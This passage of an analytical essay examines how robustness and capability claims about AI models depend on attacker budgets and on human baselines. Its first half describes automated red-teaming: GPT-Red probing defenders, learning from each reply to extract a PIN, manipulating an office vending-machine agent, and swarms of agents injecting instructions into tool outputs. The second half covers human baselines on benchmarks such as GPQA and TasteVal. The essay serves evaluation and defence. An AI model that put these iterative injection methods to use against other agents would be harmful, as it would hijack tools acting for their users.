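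GPT-Red sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response to a draft attack, and often also the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. This is closer to gray-box access than to the black-box access Wallace and colleagues describe. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email would normally see neither. Few attackers could afford GPT-Red's training, which took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning, the last major stage of training, on its recent commercial models.

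### Learning from each reply

The researchers separately tested how much an attacker gains by seeing the defender's replies. The same language model either made independent attempts and kept the best, or saw each reply before writing the next attempt, with the same number of calls to the defender in both conditions. Success rose with the number of calls in both, but it rose further when the attacker saw the replies, and this advantage was largest when there were many calls.

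A failed attack can still help the attacker because the defender's reply contains information. Suppose the defender is protecting a four-digit PIN. Fourteen random guesses have about a 0.14% chance of including it. But if each reply reveals which half of the remaining numbers contains the PIN, 14 replies are always enough, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is more than the 10,000 possible PINs. Wallace and colleagues show GPT-Red finding a PIN with this kind of search. Replies usually reveal less than that, but they can still show whether the defender noticed the attack or came close to obeying it.

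*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports success rates for another attacker that revises its attempts. On customer-management tasks, the attacker had succeeded about 37% of the time after one round, over 85% after three and nearly 100% after ten. Three independent tries with a 37% chance each would succeed at least once only about 75% of the time.

GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public competition and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Some of that gap is due to access to the defender. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

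GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine that a language model ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the machine itself, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Like Pelrine, it benefited from being able to study its target beforehand.

### What the training did for the defender

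OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. They also kept whole types of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-back sets.

GPT-5.6 did better in other tests. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes in the chat itself to try to override the developer's instructions. On one difficult class of these, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

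The failure rates range from 0.05% to nearly 50%, depending on the attacks, and the claim "GPT-5.6 is robust to prompt injection" could refer to any of them. The competition test probably overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because it left out the other safeguards around the model.

The test could also understate what a retrained attacker would achieve, as tests of KataGo against known attackers did. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the test but had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects the process to continue, with each more robust model helping to train a stronger attacker.

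### How small failure rates add up

Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a 0.1% success rate and to two of the rates for GPT-5.6. The 3.8% rate comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, which notes that a sizable number of such attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

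| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% |

When a developer reports that a model resists 99.9% of attacks, the figure applies to an attacker who tries once. An attacker who can send 1,000 emails has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once against the same model, so the claim has to include the number of tries.

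The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 17.8% success rate for a single attack on the model when it was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 of them would fail about once in 10¹⁷ cases, but in the tests such attackers failed 21.4% of the time.

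The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking one system on every task, while another system always breaks on a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest. A single try succeeds 10% of the time against either system. Ten tries would break the first system on 65% of tasks, but the second on only 10%.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern in tests of eight models on 215 scenarios. Attackers had up to five tries, and 64.8% of the 1,017 successful attacks worked on the first. If the tests paired each model with each scenario once, attackers succeeded on the first try in about 38% of cases and within five tries in about 59%. Five independent tries at the first-try rate would have succeeded in about 91%. In a smaller trial, some retries could not work because the target never read the planted text or never used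 the tool that the attack depended on.

Learning from replies has the opposite effect, as the three-round DTap result shows. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger, so testers can reliably find out what 1,000 tries achieve only by running them all.

### The cost and order of the tries

A count of attempts also treats every attempt as equal. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% failure rate, although the second took ten times as much effort.

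Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations that the attacker's computers perform. A language model with N parameters (weights) takes about 2NL operations to process L tokens (words or pieces of words). The total also includes the operations of any model that writes the attacks and of the one that judges them. They then find the average amount of computation at which half the attacks have succeeded. Their measure counts the computation needed to use an attacker, whereas Tseng and colleagues' training-compute robustness counts the computation needed to create one. GPT-Red would probably require little computation by Ehghaghi and colleagues' measure, but it would require an extremely large amount by Tseng and colleagues'.

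The study tested ten models with up to about 8 billion parameters, using three attack methods. One applies ready-made templates to a request, another has a language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses the target's weights to search for text that makes it comply. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

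| Attack | Success in 10 tries, small | Success in 10 tries, large | Cost to reach 50%, small | Cost to reach 50%, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewriting | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Search with weights | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |

The search and the templates succeed equally often against the small model, but the search costs more than twice as much. Against the large model, it costs about 18 times as much. Making the model larger raised the cost of the search 20-fold but the cost of the templates less than threefold, so it provides little protection if attackers can choose the cheaper method.

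Extra safety training had mixed effects too. For one version of Qwen3, it reduced the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but the rate for the search with weights rose from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have misjudged the training's effect.

None of the attacks needed enough time or computing power to deter anybody. On one graphics processor, the faster attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request, or half an hour to an hour for 200 requests, and the search took one to three minutes per request. The measure is useful for comparing small models, but it leaves out the human skill needed to invent an attack, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to particular defences.

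An attacker's knowledge can matter more than computation. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares orders for trying 30 published attacks, with a limit of five tries per request. Against GPT-5.2, a random order succeeded on 19% of requests. Starting with the attacks that had worked best on other requests raised this to 77%. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order succeeded on 83% and the informed order on 99%. GPT-5.2 therefore looks much safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro against an uninformed attacker, but an attacker who knows which attacks have worked best narrows the gap from 64 percentage points to 22.

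That knowledge goes out of date when the defence changes. After the researchers added a filter to GPT-5.2, the order that had reached 77% succeeded on only 19% of requests. A scheduler that used a language model's advice and learned from earlier results reached 34.6%.

Models can also rank differently when a test allows a conversation of several messages instead of a single message, as Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco.

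### Results that expire

A robustness claim can become misleading within a few months because attackers' tools keep improving, even if it states the number of tries, the amount of computing used and the attacker's access. A model that was hard to break in January may be easy to break in June without having changed. Scores from different years then reflect the attackers' tools as much as the models' robustness, which is a serious objection to using tool-assisted adversaries as a standard.

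*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on attacks by other models. The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user and an attacker can add text to one tool's output. The attacker wins if the model then makes a specific tool call, unrelated to the user's task, with nearly all the details right. Most of these calls would do no harm by themselves, because the researchers wanted to measure whether models follow planted instructions separately from whether they recognise danger.

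The attacker is a group of 16 agents that use the same language model, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries, so the group has up to 320 per scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each of three Gemini models, with no outside filters, resisted the first 150 tries. The columns show which model the attackers used.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
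|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score if tested only against three of the four attackers. The strongest attacker broke it in 13 of 100 scenarios, and in 34 when allowed all 320 tries. By contrast, recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks that people wrote in a public competition, a test that Kurakin and colleagues consider nearly saturated.

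Attackers also improve as they gain experience with a target. The agents in the table start with a fixed collection of strategies from earlier runs. When Argon's agents instead started with none but saved each successful strategy for later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34% to 5%, with the same limit of 150 tries per scenario.

The usual reply is to date the claim and describe the attacker. It will always be true that in late 2026 Gemini 4 Argon resisted 66 of these 100 scenarios when 16 agents running the same model had 320 tries at each. The result becomes outdated only as evidence of the model's safety against later attackers, and testers can update that evidence by repeating the test with newer attackers.

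Repeated tests also make results from different dates comparable, provided that testers run new attackers against old models. Against the Argon attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 31%, an improvement of 56 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% against the 3.6 Flash attacker, and comparing that score with Gemini 4 Argon's 87% would show an improvement of only 8 points.

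This reply answers the objection about comparisons, but the tests require a lot of computation. Kurakin and colleagues ran four attackers against seven defenders. Those 28 pairings allow up to 896,000 queries to the defenders, at 320 tries for each of 100 scenarios, not counting the attackers' own computation. Adding one new defender and one new attacker adds 12 pairings. Old models also have to remain available after their developers stop offering them to customers.

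Repeating a test also requires access to the attacker, and most attackers were never made available. Kurakin and colleagues note that few researchers share their attacking programs or models, because others could misuse them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for the same reason. The only reusable public attacker that Kurakin and colleagues found broke an older Gemini model in 2 of 80 scenarios from another test, and a version of their own attacker broke it in 6 with at most 25 queries. The difference could be chance, but both results are far below what their full method achieved elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore repeat the weak tests but not the developers' strongest ones, which depend on attackers that only the developers have.

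### What developers and regulators ask for

All the large developers now test their models against automated attackers, but they describe the attackers' resources differently. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to a claim that specifies the attacker's budget. According to VentureBeat, it separates results by the kind of software the model uses, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. In a test where the model operated a computer screen, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding test, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. Averaging the results would have hidden this difference. Another Anthropic card has separate sections on outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

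Short summaries can easily omit whether an attack success rate is a share of scenarios or of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's review of the card for Claude Fable 5, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

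OpenAI gives more detail about how it trains its attackers. Before GPT-Red, it trained an attacker to target a web-browsing agent. That attacker could test each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues compare the training budget with that of OpenAI's commercial models but don't state the budget in dollars or processor-hours, so an outsider can't work out what it would take to match.

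Google says it aims to make its attacks as strong as possible. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that "weak attacks do little to inform us" about how vulnerable a system is. The study by Kurakin and colleagues goes further by reporting the number of tries and showing how the results change with the attacker.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to draw out a model's capabilities in evaluations as well as realistic misusers could. If the same standard were applied to attacks, testers would give the attacker the resources that actual misusers have, and those resources would grow as misusers' tools improved. A developer would then need to rerun its tests when a strong new attacking model became public, even if its own model hadn't changed.

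It is hard to decide what tools to assume misusers have. GPT-Red is probably stronger than anything most of them could use today, so a test against it would be stricter than the code's wording requires. But Kurakin and colleagues' agents run on general-purpose models, and anyone with access to a similar model could build a similar group of agents. A test that assumes misusers work by hand would therefore already be unrealistic.

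## Benchmark scores compared with people who have tools

Many claims about what language models can do come from tests in which nobody tries to make the model fail. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To compare a model with people, testers also need a human baseline, which is the score a group of people got on the same tasks. If those people used tools, the model is being compared with people plus their tools, as chess engines were compared with centaurs (human players assisted by engines). Changing the tools can turn the model's win into a loss even though the model stays the same.

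### How testers make a human baseline

Researchers disagree about whom testers should recruit. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to see the full range of human ability. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems against adults who already have the relevant skill. If only a fifth of adults can do a task, a model that matches the median skilled adult is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 90th percentile of all adults.

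A hurried or badly paid person is easy to beat, and the people used as comparators vary widely in pay and preparation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) puts the cost of its expert researchers' time at $119 an hour, about 33 times what crowdworkers earned on one of the reading tests that Declerck and colleagues examined. The experts also got 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading before the test.

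Finally, evaluators must decide which resources people may use. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should describe the resources people had during the test, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. Those without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. Three reports are a small sample, and developers may have improved since. But if a report doesn't state what the people in the comparison could look up, readers can't tell what level of human performance the model exceeded.

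### GPQA

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), each with four possible answers, and tried to make them too hard for an outsider with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the scores of human experts, non-experts and GPT-4, one of the best language models when the test came out. The experts had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field. The non-experts were highly skilled people who spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

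| Comparator | Comparator's score | GPT-4's score minus the comparator's |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | +14 points |
| Non-experts with the web | 34% | +5 points |
| Experts | 65% | −26 points |
| Experts, discounting questions they later judged flawed | 74% | −35 points |

GPT-4 scored 39%, which was above the human score in one row of the table and far below it in the next. The table also shows that a tool can do little for a person who lacks the knowledge to use it. It can't show how much the web helped non-experts, because it has no row for non-experts without web access.

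If someone repeated the test today, the non-expert row would mean something different, because anyone with unrestricted web access can now ask a language model the question and copy its answer.

Models have since passed the scores in every row. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, so the model got about seven questions wrong. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described the subset as a good way to tell the best models apart. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the subset from its overall index because models had saturated it, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

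The page compares GPT-6 Astra's score with experts' 65% and non-experts' 34%, but those figures come from the full set of 448 questions. Diamond is the subset that experts could answer and most non-experts got wrong. The GPQA paper, by Rein and colleagues, reports that experts scored about 81% on Diamond, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead over them from about 31 points to 15. Experts scored below 100% because Diamond includes some questions that one expert first answered wrongly before recognising the mistake.

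A new group of experts might score somewhat below 81%, because the makers chose the questions partly based on the first group's answers. To beat GPT-6 Astra, the new group would have to miss fewer than 4% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably ahead of most individual experts, but the margin is uncertain.

### What "superhuman" means on the Levels of AGI scale

A superhuman system on this scale has to outperform 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues call it an open question whether those humans can use tools, including AI-powered ones, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety technology would be uninformative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some.

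"Levels of AGI" grades both Stockfish and AlphaFold as superhuman, but the two grades seem to need different rules. Stockfish is superhuman only when compared with people who play without engines, since anyone with a copy of Stockfish could play as well as it does. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earns the grade by doing better than the world's top scientists. Scientists have long used software to make such predictions, so the people in that comparison had tools.

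"100% of humans" is also a much stricter condition than a percentile. A system at the 99th percentile stays there if one person in a thousand gets a better tool or learns a trick, but a system loses the superhuman grade if even one person does so. The superhuman grade therefore needs a rule about tools more than any other grade does.

Morris and colleagues allow a general system to have some failures, but they expect that after enough testing, any that remain will be too unusual to matter in practice. That is reasonable when tasks arrive by chance, but KataGo's failures with large rings were also very unusual until people had a reason to build rings on purpose.

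### Twenty-four researchers with an AI coder

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had better experimental taste in AI research than human experts. They define experimental taste as skill in designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once somebody has chosen the problem. Their eight tasks included selecting text to train a language model and modelling human preferences.

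A person or model acting as the researcher describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 graphics processor and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Its result is the score that the researcher's chosen solution gets on test data the researcher never sees.

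Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much processor time each side needs to reach the same score. Let s be the lower of the two final scores, and let C(s) be the processor time a researcher took to reach it, with the full budget counted for whoever finished lower. The model's multiplier is

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s).

The multiplier is 2 if the model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score from a 40-hour attempt. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching 40 hours of an expert's work in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight.

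The human side consisted of 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same coder as the models, Claude Opus 4.8, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Both sides therefore had the same tool for coding, which the test was not measuring. The freestyle chess tournaments lacked this kind of control.

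This arrangement could have held back the models, which never saw the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coder, so the split made no detectable difference. They didn't run this check on people, and the split may have held back experts who normally learn from writing the code.

The baseline for each task was the best expert attempt. If each expert took one task, an average of three people attempted each. The best of n people drawn at random is on average at the n/(n + 1) point of the population, so the best of three is at about the 75th percentile. Opus 5.5 therefore beat a good expert in this group, which is a much weaker result than outperforming 100% of humans. The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because their best attempt was measured against the average of the model's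 six attempts at each task.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model judge the originality of 540 solutions by other models. None contained an invented component, meaning one that didn't already exist in the literature, but neither did the experts' solutions. About 20% of those followed a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. The models' lack of inventions is therefore weaker evidence of a serious limit on AI research than it would be without the human results.

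The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 showed better judgement on these tasks, designing experiments more efficiently than good experts who had an AI to write their code but not to advise them. It doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who could consult it, since that expert could do at least about as well by passing on its suggestions.

An expert might also improve on them. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A person working with the model might do better than the model alone just by catching false improvements, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test pairs.

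The result also depends on which resource testers hold equal. Both sides had the same processor time, but an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, somebody could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. A comparison at equal cost would probably favour the model more.

The tasks may overstate models' abilities, since each came with a quick, reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the experts in that comparison had still seen their scores. A model can also beat experts in a controlled test and still not meet the standard expected of an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six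 leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real work tasks from Epoch.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmarks have no opponent, but the people who write them can act a little like one. The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam came from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that this is why the first scores were so low. In their instructions to reviewers, printed in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers warn that a question may stump models without testing advanced knowledge.

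This kind of selection can make people appear more capable than models of equal ability. Suppose a model and a person can each answer a random half of 1,000 questions, with each half chosen independently. If the organisers keep only the questions that the model missed, the model scores zero on the finished test and the person scores about 50%. A second model of the same ability that wasn't used in the selection might also score about 50% and look like a huge advance. Real models share many weaknesses, so the false advance would be smaller.

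GPQA Diamond has the opposite bias, against people with a tool, because its questions were chosen from those that most non-experts got wrong even with web access.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a milder filter to questions that are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark is an organised search for tasks that people can typically do and a system can't. Morris and colleagues write that a tester can show that a system has not reached a level of general ability by finding such tasks.

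The Google team started from elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They tried each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and needed no special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. The final benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

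If models make independent errors 1% of the time, about 18% of candidate questions would pass the filter. At a 5% error rate, about 64% would. So a question could get in because of one chance error, whereas Humanity's Last Exam required models to fail. Even so, the selection probably makes the benchmark harder for models than a random sample of equally simple questions.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant in a group right on every try. With several tries, all five succeeded at least once in every group. They therefore seem to have the ability but apply it unreliably, especially with pictures, which accounted for most of the remaining errors.

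The stricter rule lowers anyone's score. A person who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The models' 86% should therefore be compared with the score of people who have to answer the same variants repeatedly, because a single-try score would overstate how well people do. The natural comparison is with a person who has no tools, since Kelly and colleagues limited the test to single replies so that the results would reflect the model without outside tools.

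### When AI help makes people worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that ranking comparators by their equipment, from an unaided person at the bottom to a person with the best AI at the top, often gives the wrong order. They combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

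The differences here are in standard deviations, which puts different kinds of score on one scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show both patterns with the same accuracy of AI:

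| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, a new system that scored 71% would beat people who had AI help but do worse than the AI that was helping them. Testers who base a capability claim on a comparison with AI-assisted people therefore also have to report how the assisting AI scores on its own.

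These averages come from systems much older and weaker than today's, and they don't show how well people do with current models. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and almost no experiment divided the work according to what the person and the AI each did best. Tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

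The people in these experiments also had little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

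When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by about 0.30 standard deviations. When people got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the gain includes zero, and no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else could explain the difference. The difference is still a good reason to give people practice before they serve as AI-assisted comparators. The amateurs on team ZackS had learned which positions each of their engines misjudged, while someone who first sees an AI on the day of the test doesn't know where it goes wrong.

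### Choosing the comparator

When a claim is about human ability, the fair comparison is with an unaided person. Examples include "Stockfish plays chess better than any human" and the claim that models still make mistakes that people wouldn't. Testers can require people to work alone without deciding whether a tool can be part of its user's mind. They should then exclude tools for everything the claim covers. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, excluded AI advice but supplied a coder.

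To support a claim that a system should take over someone's work, the system should be compared with a person who has ordinary tools. Suppose, to extend an example from Morris and colleagues, that drivers without safety technology have 4 crashes per million miles, drivers with automatic braking have 2, and a self-driving car has 3. The self-driving car is safer than an unaided driver, but replacing drivers who have automatic braking with self-driving cars would increase crashes by half.

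Ordinary tools are also the right baseline for some claims about danger. If a developer says a model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a weapon, testers need to know what novices could already do with a search engine and other public sources. In many jobs the ordinary tools now include a language model, so testers describing a baseline have to state which model people used and how much practice they had with it.

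A claim that a new AI system improves on what people can already achieve should be tested against people using the best AI that came before it. These people can use any earlier tool, but not the new system. The results table should also include a row for the best earlier AI working alone, because adding a person may have lowered its score.

Testing the claim that people no longer contribute anything requires comparing the new system alone with a skilled and practised person using that same system. The system alone can't be expected to win by much, since the person can simply accept its answers, but a tie would support the claim. None of the benchmarks above included this comparison.

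Any baseline that includes AI also needs a date. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, an expert given the best AI in September would be using a model half as efficient as the best one available in December.
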